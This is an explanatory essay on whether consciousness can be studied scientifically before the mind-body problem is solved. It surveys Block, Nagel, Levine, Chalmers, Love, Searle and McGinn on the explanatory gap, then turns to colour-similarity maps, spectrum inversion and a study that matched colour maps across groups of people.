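# Can consciousness be studied scientifically before the mind-body problem is solved, and what counts as evidence about subjective experience?

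## What is the mind-body problem, and why might it have to be solved first?

The mind-body problem is the question of how mental states relate to physical states. Every attempt to solve the part of it that concerns experience has failed so far. When someone burns a hand on a hot pan, a physiologist can follow the signal from the skin to the brain and back to the muscles that pull the hand away, but nobody has explained why the burn also hurts.

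Consciousness science tries to study experience with the usual methods of psychology and neuroscience: brain scans, behavioural tests and people's own reports of what they see and feel. Researchers in the field run their experiments without an agreed solution to the mind-body problem. Whether it makes sense to do the experiments first depends partly on what they are trying to find out, which the word "consciousness" leaves unclear.

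### Experience, access and being awake

Many bad arguments about consciousness shift from one meaning of the word to another. In *Some Concepts of Consciousness*, the philosopher Block distinguishes the two meanings that matter most. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, such as the pain of a burn or the look of a red apple. There is something it is like for the being that has it. Block concedes that he cannot define it without circularity. People can only offer examples and synonyms, and the plainest synonym is "experience".

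Access consciousness means that information is available to a system for reasoning, report and the control of action. The cook knows that the pan is hot, can warn other people about it, and reaches for a cloth next time. Access and experience usually occur together, so they are easy to confuse. Block distinguishes them with an example in which you are deep in conversation and realise at noon that a pneumatic drill has been digging up the street outside for some time. On his reading, you experienced the noise all along, but you could think about it, mention it or act on it only from noon.

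This is not decisive, because your ears and brain may have registered the drill before noon without your experiencing it. Asking you at 11:55 would not have helped, as the question would have drawn your attention to the noise. Block knows that the example bothers people who distrust introspection, and claims only that it shows the two concepts are distinct.

He also describes the reverse case, access without experience. In blindsight, patients with damage to the first visual area of the cortex insist that they see nothing in part of their visual field, although they can often guess correctly whether an X or an O appeared there. They lack access as well as experience, since they cannot reason from the information until someone makes them guess. So Block imagines a "superblindsighter" who learns to prompt himself to guess and then simply knows there is an X, with no visual experience of it.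 No such patient seems to exist, but the description makes sense, and his argument requires only that.

Block uses an example from the history of science to show why the distinction between access and experience matters. Experimenters in seventeenth-century Florence used a single term for heat and temperature. When they tested whether a source could melt paraffin, source A came out hotter than source B, but when they measured how much ice each could melt in a given time, B came out hotter than A. Their measurements were sound, but they were treating two different quantities as one. A psychologist who tests for access and reports a result about experience may be making the same mistake.

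Being awake is different from both, since a dreamer has experiences while asleep. The philosopher John Searle once picked out consciousness as whatever begins when a person wakes and lasts until dreamless sleep, coma or death. Block objects that this picks out too many things, because access also begins on waking. *Consciousness science* (2025), a review of the field, makes a related distinction between the level of consciousness, which concerns whether a whole creature is conscious, and its contents, such as the sight of a red chair.

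### The problem and the main positions on it

Physicalists hold that experiences are physical states, or that physical states completely determine them. The pain of the burn is then nothing more than activity in the nervous system. Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, regardless of what material plays that role. Pain, for example, is the state that damage causes and that makes a creature pull away, complain and take more care. On this view, a mind is more like software than hardware. Many functionalists are also physicalists, because they think only physical things play these roles.

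Dualists think that experiences exist in addition to the physical, though laws of nature may connect the two. Panpsychists think the basic constituents of matter have experience, or some very simple forerunner of it, so brains do not have to produce it from nothing. Illusionists deny that phenomenal consciousness exists as people ordinarily conceive of it, and think we need to explain instead why everyone is so sure of having it.

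These disagreements can affect what a scientist concludes. If an animal has nothing like human pain nerves but behaves in every way like a creature in pain, a functionalist has good reason to say that it is in pain, but a physicalist who identifies pain with the activity of human nerve fibres has to say that it is not.

The difficulty for physicalists is known as the explanatory gap, the apparent failure of any physical description to explain why a state feels as it does, or feels like anything. Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, introduced it by comparing two sentences. "Heat is the motion of molecules" leaves out nothing important. Before anyone knew about molecules, people thought of heat as whatever expands the mercury in a thermometer, makes gases rise and so on, and the motion of molecules accounts for all of that. "Pain is the firing of C-fibres" (a type of nerve fibre) likewise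 explains how damage to the skin leads to avoidance. But pain also feels a certain way, and nothing about the firing of C-fibres seems to fit that feeling better than some other feeling.

Levine's claim concerned what people can explain. An identity might be true and still look arbitrary to us, so he did not conclude that physicalism is false. He has since become more doubtful of physicalism, according to Closer To Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*.

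The hard problem, as the philosopher David Chalmers calls it, is to explain why physical processes come with experience at all. *How Can We Construct a Science of Consciousness?* (Chalmers, 2004) describes the problem in terms of two kinds of data. Third-person data are facts about behaviour and the brain that any observer can record. First-person data are facts about experience as known to the person having it. When someone listens to music, the third-person data include the sound, its effects on the ear and the auditory cortex, and anything the listener says. How the music sounds to the listener is a first-person datum, and Chalmers thinks a science of music that left it out would be seriously incomplete.

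The "easy" problems are about explaining third-person data, such as how the brain discriminates between stimuli, integrates information or controls speech. They are easy only in the sense that researchers know what kind of solution to look for. They need to find a mechanism that performs the function, as Watson and Crick found a molecule that could pass on hereditary traits. Chalmers thinks this approach fails for experience, because one can describe every mechanism and still ask why its operation feels like something. The philosopher Daniel Dennett disagreed, holding that once scientists have explained all the functions, nothing is left to explain. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 62.4 percent said the hard problem is genuine and 29.7 percent said it does not exist.

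### Four theories that scientists test

Scientific theories of consciousness mostly propose which processes go with experience. *Consciousness science* cites a survey that found over 200 approaches, but four come up repeatedly.

According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, so that memory, attention, speech and other specialised systems can all use it. In higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the brain also represents that state, so a person consciously sees red only if they have a further state, usually itself unconscious, that represents the seeing. In recurrent processing theory, experience depends on feedback from later stages of processing to earlier ones, and feedback within the visual cortex alone may be enough for a visual experience. Proponents of integrated information theory start from features they think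 every experience must have, and infer what kind of physical system could have them. They hold that consciousness is a system's integrated cause-effect structure, and write its amount as Φ (phi).

Global workspace theory and recurrent processing theory can differ on whether you were conscious of the drill outside the window before noon. If your brain had not broadcast the noise by then, global workspace theory implies that you were not. On recurrent processing theory, you might have been, provided there was feedback in the brain areas that process sound. The two theories may not be explaining the same thing, since global workspace theory is mainly a theory of access.

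### Three answers to the question of order

One answer is that science can never reach experience, and *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (2026) comes close to this view. In that paper, science means findings that any observer could in principle reproduce, including a machine or an alien civilisation. Such findings have to be independent of individual points of view, but an experience exists only from a point of view. *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism* (2026) examines the more radical idea that some facts are irreducibly first-personal. On this view, a complete third-person description of the world would include everything about the philosopher Thomas Nagel except what he would express by saying "I am Thomas Nagel". The paper grants that belief in such facts is still very unorthodox in science and analytic philosophy.

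The argument from reproducibility has a gap, because requiring that anyone be able to check a finding does not by itself rule out findings about somebody's point of view. Psychologists regularly check, or at least think they check, claims about how things look to people.

A more moderate answer is that scientists can study experience, but only after philosophers have settled what it is and how it could relate to a brain. Nagel argued in 1974 that nobody yet understood what it would mean for an essentially subjective state to be an objective, physical one, and that a physical theory of mind would have to wait for more thought about that. Levine's paper contains what may be the best argument for this order, although his target was physicalism and not the practice of neuroscience. If pain is a physical state, we still need to know which one. Aliens might behave just as we do when hurt but have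 hydraulic valves where we have C-fibres. Levine argues that as long as the explanatory gap remains, no evidence could determine whether pain is the firing of C-fibres or something broader that includes the opening of valves. If he is right, experiments alone will not answer the question. Anyone who puts the philosophy first and also suspects, with the philosopher Colin McGinn, that human beings are not clever enough to solve the mind-body problem must also suspect that scientists will never be able to study experience.

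The remaining answer, which is much older than the brain scanner, is that the science can start now and may even help to settle the philosophy. In *The Problem of Consciousness in Its Biological Aspects*, an address published in *Science*, Minot (1902) told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that philosophy had no older problem than consciousness, and that science had only just taken it up. Minot, an anatomist at Harvard Medical School and the association's president, thought that a satisfactory definition was out of reach for the time being and that it mattered more to gather positive knowledge "than to hunt for ultimate interpretations". He even suggested, too optimistically, that the biology of consciousness had settled the philosophers' dispute about whether an external world exists.

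Minot proposed that consciousness serves "to dislocate in time the reactions from sensations". For example, a child grabs a hot object and gets hurt. The next time, the child combines the memory of that sensation with the present one and leaves the object alone. This account is reasonable, but it seems to describe access consciousness, since it would apply equally well to a creature that stored the information and felt no pain. Minot admitted that he had described what consciousness does and not what it is.

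Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch made much the same appeal 88 years later in *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness* (1990). They declared the time "ripe for an attack on the neural basis of consciousness". They too declined to define consciousness but, unlike Minot, thought it premature to ask what it is for. They felt that the question of whether two people see the same red was "for the moment, best left on one side". They expected to return to it once researchers had found the neural correlate of seeing red, the smallest neural system that goes together with that experience.

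An obvious complaint is that they had put aside the very thing at issue. Chalmers avoids this complaint, which makes him the most interesting defender of starting now. He agrees with the pessimists that no third-person account will wholly explain experience, but he thinks a science of experience is "entirely possible". Experiences and brain processes vary together in regular ways, so researchers can collect data on both and look for bridging principles, which are general rules stating which physical or functional states go with which experiences. They can do this without first accepting or rejecting physicalism.

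Someone who thinks consciousness researchers have the philosophy wrong can still want them to continue. The essay *No ghost in the machine*, whose author is sceptical of the usual realist picture of consciousness, compares research that assumes this picture to the astronomy of Tycho Brahe. Tycho placed the earth at the centre of the universe, but his observations helped his successors to replace that model. The essay adds that correcting the mistake earlier would probably have helped.

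### Detecting, describing and explaining

People who disagree about whether the mind-body problem must be solved first often have different scientific tasks in mind. Detecting experience means finding out whether a being has experiences, or whether a particular sight or sound produced one. Describing experience means saying what it is like and how it is organised, such as which colours look alike, how bright a light seems or where a pain is. Explaining experience means saying why it exists and why it takes the form it does.

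Success at one of these does not bring success at the others. Doctors who want to know whether an unresponsive patient is conscious can send a magnetic pulse into the cortex and measure how complex the brain's response is. *Consciousness science* calls the method promising for such patients, and doctors can use it without knowing why a complex response should go with experience. Ernst Weber and Gustav Fechner, who founded the experimental study of sensation in the nineteenth century, related the felt brightness of a light to its physical properties without a theory of why light looks like anything. Closer To Truth's *Crick and Koch's Neural Correlates of Consciousness* asks whether proof that one group of neurons was both necessary and sufficient for a certain experience would explain that experience, and it is hard to see how it would. Signorelli, Cea and Prentner (2026), in *We need to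 explain subjective experience*, suggest that the explanation may not be mechanistic.

The mind-body problem may hinder detecting and describing consciousness as well as explaining it. Mckilliam's *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* gives a reason to think so. A theory might leave consciousness feeling as mysterious as ever. Separately, researchers have such limited access to experience that they may be unable to tell which of several theories is correct. Levine's aliens raise both problems. A doctor deciding whether to give one an anaesthetic would not need an explanation of pain, but would need to know whether the alien's valves can produce it.

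## Does the explanatory gap put experience beyond the reach of science?

Better instruments and theories close many gaps in scientific knowledge, but some philosophers think they cannot close the explanatory gap, because it comes from the nature of objective description. If they are right, even a perfect brain scanner would not narrow it. These philosophers disagree about how much of the science of consciousness this would rule out.

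### Nagel's bat

The best-known argument of this kind is in Nagel's *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974). Most bats perceive the world by echolocation, using the echoes of their high-frequency shrieks to judge the distance, size, shape, motion and texture of whatever is around them. Nagel assumes everyone will agree that bats, as mammals, have experiences. But no human sense works like sonar, so we have no reason to think that using it feels like anything we can imagine. Picturing yourself with webbed arms, catching insects in your mouth at dusk and hanging upside down in an attic all day, tells you what it would be like for you to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat.

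Biologists face no such obstacle when they study the bat's brain. Nagel's argument depends on this difference, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. Only someone who can take up a creature's point of view, at least in imagination, can fully understand what its experiences are like.
2. A description becomes more objective as it depends less on any particular point of view.
3. So a more objective description of an experience takes us further from what the experience is like.

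Nagel has in mind a type of viewpoint that similar creatures share, so Premise 1 does not mean that experiences are private. He thinks one person can know what another person's experience is like. He also thinks this kind of understanding comes in degrees. Some blind people detect objects by clicking or tapping a cane, and someone who knew what that was like might be able to roughly imagine a bat's sonar.

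Premise 2 works well for most of science. A Martian without eyes could understand lightning as a physical phenomenon without knowing how a flash looks to us. It would miss nothing about lightning, because the look of the flash is only an effect lightning has on creatures with eyes. We cannot set appearances aside in the same way when we study experience, because how things appear to the creature is what we want to describe.

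This contrast is convincing, but it concerns what we can understand, and Nagel says it would be a mistake to conclude from it that physicalism is false. Suppose someone locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe and finds a butterfly there weeks later. They have good reason to believe that the butterfly was once the caterpillar, even if they have no idea how that could be. We may be in the same position with experiences and brain processes. Nagel also believes that bats feel some versions of pain, fear, hunger and lust, and that we can attribute such general types of experience to an animal based on its structure and behaviour.

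Nagel thinks scientists need a wider idea of objectivity to study experience than the one that suits physics. His 1974 essay suggested starting with an "objective phenomenology" that would describe experiences to beings who cannot have them. Readers have often taken him to mean that science cannot reach experience at all, but he calls this a misinterpretation in the preface to *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (2024), which reprints the essay.

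### Structure and dynamics

Chalmers has a shorter argument that does not mention points of view. It uses the idea of a system's structure, meaning how its parts are arranged, and its dynamics, meaning how they change over time:

1. Third-person data are data about the structure and dynamics of physical systems.
2. Structure and dynamics at a low level explain only structure and dynamics at a higher level.
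3. Explaining structure and dynamics is not enough to explain first-person data.
4. So first-person data cannot be wholly explained by third-person data.

Premise 2 allows for surprises. Someone who had only studied single cars might be surprised by a traffic jam, but the jam still consists of cars in certain positions, moving in certain ways. The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject one of its premises.

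Most critics, including Dennett, reject premise 3. *Structural qualia*, a paper that claims to solve the hard problem, offers a fully structural account of consciousness. Experiences plainly have some structure. For example, orange looks more like red than like green, and a headache has a location and a strength. If an experience consisted entirely of relations like these, the structure of the brain might explain all of it.

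But there seems to be more to the look of red than its relations to other colours. Levine compares seeing a ripe apple with seeing a cucumber. We can describe the wavelengths, the retina's response and the brain processing for each, but it seems just as easy to imagine the cucumber's brain process going with the experience of red as with the experience of green. Anyone who trusts this kind of imagining will accept premise 3, but a physicalist may reply that people can imagine impossible things.

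Chalmers also mentions the philosopher Churchland, who accepts that first-person data need further explanation but thinks future neuroscience might provide it. One version of this view is that neuroscience could go beyond structure and dynamics in ways nobody can yet imagine, which amounts to doubting premise 1. That could happen, but hoping for it does not yet answer the argument. Chalmers's argument is probably most useful for showing where people disagree, since premise 3 will seem obvious to those who already believe in the gap and will persuade few others.

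### Is a science of experience a category error?

The cognitive scientist Bradley Love goes further than Nagel or Chalmers in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation*. He thinks that questions about phenomenal consciousness are not scientific questions at all, so asking science to answer them is a category error, like asking how much the number seven weighs. His argument is this:

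1. Science is third-personal by its nature, so its findings do not depend on who makes them.
2. Phenomenal consciousness is first-personal by its nature, because how it appears to the subject is what defines it.
3. Nobody can get from a third-person description to a first-person fact, even in principle.
4. So science cannot answer questions about phenomenal consciousness.

Some physicists think physical states exist only relative to other systems, which might seem to bring perspectives into physics. Love answers that the laws relating these perspectives are the same from every one of them. No comparable law takes us from a description of neurons to an experience.

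Love also proposes a "Meaning of Life test", which replaces the word "consciousness" in a claim with "the Meaning of Life". If the result is obviously absurd, the original may be absurd too. Love applies the test to the title of "Consciousness as Integrated Information", the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's manifesto for integrated information theory, and says the result sounds like a very tedious self-help book.

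Love describes research on neural correlates, on behavioural measures and on how experience breaks down under anaesthesia as proper science worth pursuing. He compares it to surveys about the meaning of life, which can show what people believe and when they find their lives meaningful, but not what the meaning of life is.

The Meaning of Life test does badly on Love's own examples. "The Meaning of Life breaks down under anaesthesia" is absurd, but he accepts research on the claim that experience does. He could reply that such research is really about behaviour and reports, just as surveys about the meaning of life are about opinions. But an anaesthetist wants to know whether the patient is in pain, and a paralysed patient might be in agony without being able to report it. The comparison with surveys is also weak. Most people thinking life is about having children would be little evidence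 that it is, but when someone says her tooth hurts, it usually does. Love himself notes that researchers can check a proposed biological marker of pain against what people report, even though no marker can prove or disprove that someone is in pain.

Love's argument is much stronger where no reports are available. According to integrated information theory, a suitably connected power grid might have a higher Φ than a human brain. Love asks how anyone would find out whether the grid was conscious, since it cannot give reports. He applies the same reasoning to machines, and thinks we can judge such cases only by analogy, intuition and philosophical argument. He is confident that a calculator is not conscious, but does not think science has shown this.

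### Two senses of "subjective"

The philosopher John Searle thinks that arguments like Love's rest on an ambiguity. In *How to study consciousness scientifically* (1998), he tries to correct nine philosophical mistakes that hold back research, including the idea that "consciousness is subjective but science is objective".

Searle distinguishes two senses of "subjective". A claim is epistemically subjective if its truth depends on somebody's attitudes or tastes. A thing is ontologically subjective if it exists only for a subject who experiences it. *A Compositional Model of Consciousness Based on Consciousness-Only* gives the claim that red is more beautiful than green as an example of the first, and pain as an example of the second. But a claim about pain need not be epistemically subjective. The claim that my neighbour has had a toothache since Tuesday is true or false regardless of anyone's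 attitudes or tastes, even though the toothache exists only for my neighbour.

Scientific claims must be objective in the epistemic sense, and experiences are subjective only in the ontological sense, so the two do not conflict. Love says that science also describes a world that exists independently of any observer, and gives the example that the sun would still rise if every mind disappeared tonight. But economists make true and false claims about inflation, even though money would have no value without minds.

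Searle's distinction therefore answers the quick argument that experience can't be studied scientifically because it is subjective. It does much less against Nagel, who already grants that facts about experience are in a sense "perfectly objective" but worries that only creatures of a similar kind can fully understand them. Searle also needs a way to find out which claims about experience are true, and the distinction does not provide one.

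### A solution closed to human minds

Colin McGinn thinks that brains produce experience in a way that has a natural explanation, but that humans will never grasp it, a view known as mysterianism. *Apophatic science* uses the term for any claim that people can never understand how consciousness and matter are related, whatever method of inquiry they use. Love denies that he is a mysterian because he thinks the problem is the method people are using, whereas McGinn thinks it is the limits of the human mind.

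McGinn's reasoning starts from how we form concepts. Through introspection we find experiences but nothing about how they depend on the brain, and when we examine a brain we find cells and electrical activity but no experiences. Neither method reveals the property of the brain that links the two, and McGinn thinks that no concept we could build from what they do reveal would capture it. Monkeys cannot understand electrons, and it would be surprising if human beings had no such limits.

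Human minds have limits, but it is hard to know whether this problem lies beyond them. Physicists have formed many concepts, such as curved spacetime, that are far removed from anything they can see or feel. Nagel is more hopeful than McGinn for roughly this reason. He suspects that an experience and its brain state are two aspects of a single thing we have no concept for yet. Thirst, for example, would be what a certain central state of the nervous system is like from the inside, and the tendency to drink would be its physical expression. He thinks such a concept could come from a theory that explained the mental facts, the physical facts and the correlations between them. He admits that this is very speculative, and he expects brain research to keep treating the mental and the physical as distinct for the foreseeable future.

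### Water and H2O

Physicalists often reply that the gap is an illusion. They argue that it makes no sense to ask why water is H2O, because water and H2O are the same thing. If an experience is a brain process, it likewise makes no sense to ask why the two go together.

Block (2002), in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, thinks this is partly right. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that a certain visual experience is a kind of rhythmic activity linking the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. If so, nothing explains why the experience is that activity, because genuine identities have no explanation. But we can still ask how an identity could be true, meaning how two such different concepts could pick out the same thing. We can answer that question for water and H2O, but Block says we have "no idea" how to answer it for the experience.

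In *On Leaving Out What It's Like*, Levine explains how water boils. Molecules of H2O move at various speeds, and some fast ones near the surface escape the forces that hold the liquid together. Heating the liquid raises the average energy of its molecules, and with it the pressure exerted by the escaping molecules. When this pressure equals that of the atmosphere, large bubbles form and burst at the surface, and the water boils. Once you understand the full explanation, you cannot coherently imagine H2O failing to boil at 212°F at sea level while the rest of chemistry stays the same, but you can still imagine C-fibres firing without any pain, however much you learn about them.

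On Levine's account, a successful reduction has two stages. We first work out what causal role our concept describes, and then scientists discover what plays that role. We think of water, roughly, as the stuff that is liquid at room temperature, freezes and boils at certain points, and has other such properties, and H2O turns out to be responsible for all of them. Pain also has a causal role, and neuroscientists can look for whatever plays it. But we pick out pain by how it feels, and its feel does not seem to be a causal role, so the first stage leaves out part of the concept.

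A physicalist could accept all this and still be right about what pain is. Levine thinks that our ability to imagine pain without C-fibres shows something about our own ideas but perhaps nothing about what is possible.

### Are our concepts to blame?

If the gap comes from our ideas, physicalists can try to explain why we have ideas that produce it. Nagel suggested one such explanation in a footnote to the bat essay. We imagine a pain by putting ourselves into a state a bit like pain, and a brain process by putting ourselves into a state like that of seeing one. We can always do either alone, so an experience and a brain process would seem separable even if one could never occur without the other.

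Many physicalists now develop this thought using phenomenal concepts, which are ways of thinking about an experience by having or imagining it. Block gives the example of a cramp in his leg. He can think of it as a sudden involuntary muscle contraction, or he can attend to the feeling and think of it as "this thing in my leg", and both concepts pick out the same cramp. Similarly, a neuroscientist's description and a phenomenal concept might both pick out the same experience.

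Block uses this to answer the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has always lived in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical. Block replies that Mary gains a new concept of a fact she already knew. Similarly, someone who knows that a glass contains H2O and then learns the word "water" has not discovered a second substance.

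Levine once suggested that phenomenal concepts produce a gap because they give us a substantial idea of what they refer to, while other concepts refer to things without giving us such an idea. Block offers a counterexample. We can form substantial ideas of both orange and yellowish red by imagining the colours, yet nobody finds it mysterious that orange is yellowish red.

Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, raises a more general problem. Suppose that a feature of our concepts causes the gap, and imagine a being physically identical to you that has no experiences. If we can imagine this being without the feature, then the physical facts do not explain the feature, so a new gap replaces the old one. If we cannot, then the being has the feature but still does not know what it is like to see red, so the feature does not explain how you know it. A physicalist might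 answer that this being would complain about an explanatory gap in exactly your words, and that the feature explains the complaint. Chalmers would say that you also have knowledge of an actual experience, so the two sides would still disagree about whether the physical facts explain everything about your experience.

The appeal to phenomenal concepts is a good defence of physicalism, because it shows how there could be a gap in our understanding without any gap in nature. But it does not close the gap, and Block himself says it brings us "no closer" to finding an objective concept and a subjective one that pick out the same property. He compares our position to that of people before Einstein, who had no way to understand how mass and energy could be the same thing. The appeal is still useful to scientists, because if the gap comes from our concepts, it would remain even after someone correctly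 identified the brain process that is pain. The fact that a proposed identity still feels baffling is therefore not much evidence against it.

### Explanation without mechanisms

So far, explaining experience has meant finding a mechanism that produces it. Supporters of integrated information theory instead want to explain features of experience, such as why space feels extended, by matching the structure of the experience to the causal structure of its physical basis. *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* (Ellia et al., 2021) argues that scientists wrongly assume that only objective properties can have objective explanations.

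Signorelli and colleagues agree about what needs explaining but think this approach is inconsistent. In the theory's current version, experience is most fundamental and physical things are constructs that observers infer, yet its supporters explain experience in terms of physical causes and effects. By contrast, when we explain water as H2O, we explain it in terms of the more fundamental description. Supporters could avoid the inconsistency by explaining the physical in terms of experience, but Signorelli and colleagues prefer to give up the demand for a mechanism.

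They compare the alternative to explaining football by its rules. The rules set out what has to be true for the players to be playing football, without causing the ball or the players' legs to move. An explanation of experience might likewise state the constraints that any experience or conscious organism has to meet.

Euler's proof about the bridges of Königsberg is a precise example from mathematics. The city had seven bridges, and Euler proved that nobody could cross all of them on one walk without crossing any of them twice. His proof depends only on how the bridges connect the parts of the city, so it makes no difference what they are made of. Signorelli and colleagues hope for similar proofs about experience, which would start from features that researchers had checked by interviewing many people about their experiences.

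They suggest two further kinds of explanation. One treats experience as a continuing process rather than a thing with fixed properties. The other concerns how a living organism maintains and repairs itself, and how the organisation of the whole limits what its parts can do.

These proposals could help to explain why experiences take the form they do. If all visual experience had a certain structure, for example, we might be able to prove that it must also have some other feature. It is much less clear how the proposals could explain why there is any experience at all. Signorelli and colleagues largely acknowledge this, describing their kind of explanation as a partial description that never exhausts the phenomenon.

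### What the gap would block

If the gap is real and permanent, scientists cannot explain in terms of brain mechanisms alone why a given process feels as it does or feels like anything. Chalmers accepts this and still concludes that a science of consciousness is possible, because scientists can find out which experiences go with which brain processes without being able to explain why. In Scientific American's *Understanding Consciousness Goes Beyond Exploring Brain Chemistry*, a philosopher similarly gives scientists the task of finding out which kinds of brain activity correspond to consciousness, and treats the question of why they correspond as a philosophical one.

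The gap would limit descriptions of experience much less than explanations of it. People can describe their experiences to one another because they share a point of view in Nagel's sense, and a psychologist could accept his argument and still record that orange looks closer to red than to green. Nagel expects that we would eventually "reach a blank wall" in explaining sight to someone blind from birth, but he thinks we could convey much more than we do now.

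Whether the gap would also prevent us from detecting experience depends on how much the creature resembles us. In the previous section, a doctor wondered whether an alien with hydraulic valves could feel pain. Levine points out that if we could explain why the firing of C-fibres feels as it does, we would know which of their properties mattered and could check whether the alien's valves had them. Without that explanation, the doctor cannot tell how similar to us a creature must be to share our pain. The difficulty hardly arises with a human patient, because a human whose C-fibres are firing is in pain whether pain is only the firing of C-fibres or also includes the opening of valves.

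## How much of an experience can an objective model describe?

Nagel's "objective phenomenology" would describe experiences to beings who cannot have them. He hinted that it might cover the structure of perception, though he did not expect it to capture everything. A person blind from birth, for example, may never know how orange looks but can understand that it looks more like red than like green. Psychologists now have detailed models of this structure, at least for colour. People still disagree about whether a complete model would leave anything out.

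### Facts that any conscious creature could understand

In *Objective Phenomenology*, the philosopher Andrew Lee develops Nagel's suggestion into an argument. Lee calls a fact objective if people can understand it regardless of what kinds of experience they can have. The fact that water is H2O is objective in this sense, but facts about how pain feels are not, because understanding them requires a phenomenal concept of pain. There seem to be only a few ways to get such concepts. You can attend to one of your own experiences or abstract from several. You can also extrapolate, as when you imagine a shade of blue you have never seen, or combine familiar elements, as when you imagine seeing red while hearing a trumpet. If a bat's experience of sonar is different enough from all human sensory experience, none of these methods will give us a phenomenal concept of it.

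Lee thinks that some facts about experience are objective all the same:

1. To state a structural fact is to say only that something is an experience and how it is structured, such as how many dimensions it can vary along.
2. Any creature that has experiences has what it needs to form the concept of an experience.
3. It also has what it needs to form structural concepts such as number, part and distance, because mathematics and physics use the same concepts.
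4. So structural facts about any creature's experiences are open to every other creature that has experiences.

Lee sets aside differences in intelligence, since a bat cannot do arithmetic either. Premise 3 would fail if we could grasp only the kinds of structure our own experiences have. But mathematicians understand spaces with a trillion dimensions, and presumably nobody's experiences have that many.

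Suppose we learned that an alien species had one family of experiences with exactly the same structure as human colour experience, and another that varied along seven dimensions instead of three. We would not know how either family felt, but we would know something about what it was like to be one of them. Lee argues that this is knowledge of experience even though it leaves out the qualities, because most of what we know about the physical world also concerns its structure, and nobody denies that this is physical knowledge.

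### From similarity judgements to a map

The usual way to find the structure of a family of experiences is to ask people to compare them. Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, point out that comparing two experiences is much easier than describing one. For colour, the method goes like this:

1. Show people many pairs of colours and ask how similar the two colours in each pair look.
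2. Turn each rating into a distance, so that similar colours are close together and dissimilar ones far apart.
3. Have a computer place one point for each colour, so that the distances between the points fit the ratings as closely as possible.

The resulting map places orange between red and yellow, although nobody gave the computer any information about orange. The three dimensions of the best-known colour map are hue, saturation and brightness.

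Step 2 involves some distortion. On a map of points, the distance from A to B is always the same as the distance from B to A, but *Quantum-like Qualia hypothesis* cites many experiments in which the order of comparison changed how similar people judged colours, faces and objects to be. The map loses this information unless researchers add something to it.

### Swapping red and green

Suppose that tomatoes look to one person the way grass looks to everyone else, and grass looks the way tomatoes do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* describes such cases as variants of "spectrum inversion", a thought experiment that goes back to the philosopher John Locke. The person grows up calling tomatoes "red", stops at red lights and seems normal. If nobody could ever detect the difference, two people could behave identically and have mental states with all the same causal roles,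 yet have different experiences, which would make functionalism false.

Whether anyone could detect the swap depends on the shape of the colour map. A simplified map might have only four colours, with invented distances between them. In the symmetrical version, red, yellow, green and blue are at the corners of a square, in that order. In the lopsided version, yellow is closer to green.

| Pair | Symmetrical map | Symmetrical, red and green swapped | Lopsided map | Lopsided, red and green swapped |
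|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red–yellow | 7 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Yellow–green | 7 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Green–blue | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Blue–red | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Red–green | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Yellow–blue | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

On the symmetrical map, the swap changes none of the distances. A square fits onto itself in eight ways, so there are eight ways to assign the four experiences to the four colours, and we could not tell from similarity ratings which one was right. The lopsided map fits onto itself in only one way. Someone with swapped experiences would see a tomato the way other people see grass, but would see a lemon the same way they do, and so would rate the two 6 apart when everyone else said 9.

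Human colour experience is asymmetrical. For instance, the purest yellow is light, while the purest blue is dark. In *Asymmetry among Hering primaries thwarts the Inverted spectrum argument*, MacLaury (1999) concludes that if someone's experiences of red and green, or of yellow and blue, were swapped, the swap would show up when they chose the best example of each colour from a standard chart.

The psychologist Palmer had hoped to defend functionalism by limiting which colour inversions could go undetected. *Why asymmetries in color space cannot save functionalism* (1999) objects that many other rearrangements of colours would still go undetected, and that the asymmetry is an accident of human visual systems. The second objection seems right to me about functionalism, which is supposed to hold for all possible creatures, including any with a symmetrical colour space. It matters much less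 to a psychologist who wants to know whether actual people have swapped colours.

### Matching maps without colour names

Researchers who compare two people's colour maps usually assume that your experience of a red patch corresponds to mine, which is what spectrum inversion calls into question. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) avoided this assumption in *Is my "red" your "red"?*. They collected similarity ratings for 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 people who described themselves as colour-blind, whose reports they checked with an online test. They then drew two separate groups of 128 people and built a map for each.

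An algorithm received the two maps as clouds of points without colour labels. It looked for the pairing in which each point's distances to the rest of its own cloud best resembled its partner's distances in the other cloud. Only afterwards did the researchers use the labels, to see how often the algorithm had matched a colour with itself. They did this for 20 random pairs of groups in each comparison, with these average results:

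| Groups compared | Correct colour was the best match | Among the best three | Among the best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The failure in the third row is informative because a conventional comparison could have missed it. In one such pair of groups, the distances in the two maps had a correlation of 0.66, so the maps were broadly alike. But reds and greens were close together on the colour-blind group's map, and this local difference was probably enough to make the algorithm fail.

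The success in the first row does not establish that any two individuals have the same colour map, because two random samples from one population will have similar averages even if its members differ a good deal from one another. The result does suggest that the average map is lopsided, because the algorithm could not have distinguished the correct pairing from a swapped one on a symmetrical map. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that comparing individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each person, but their participants gave at most 162.

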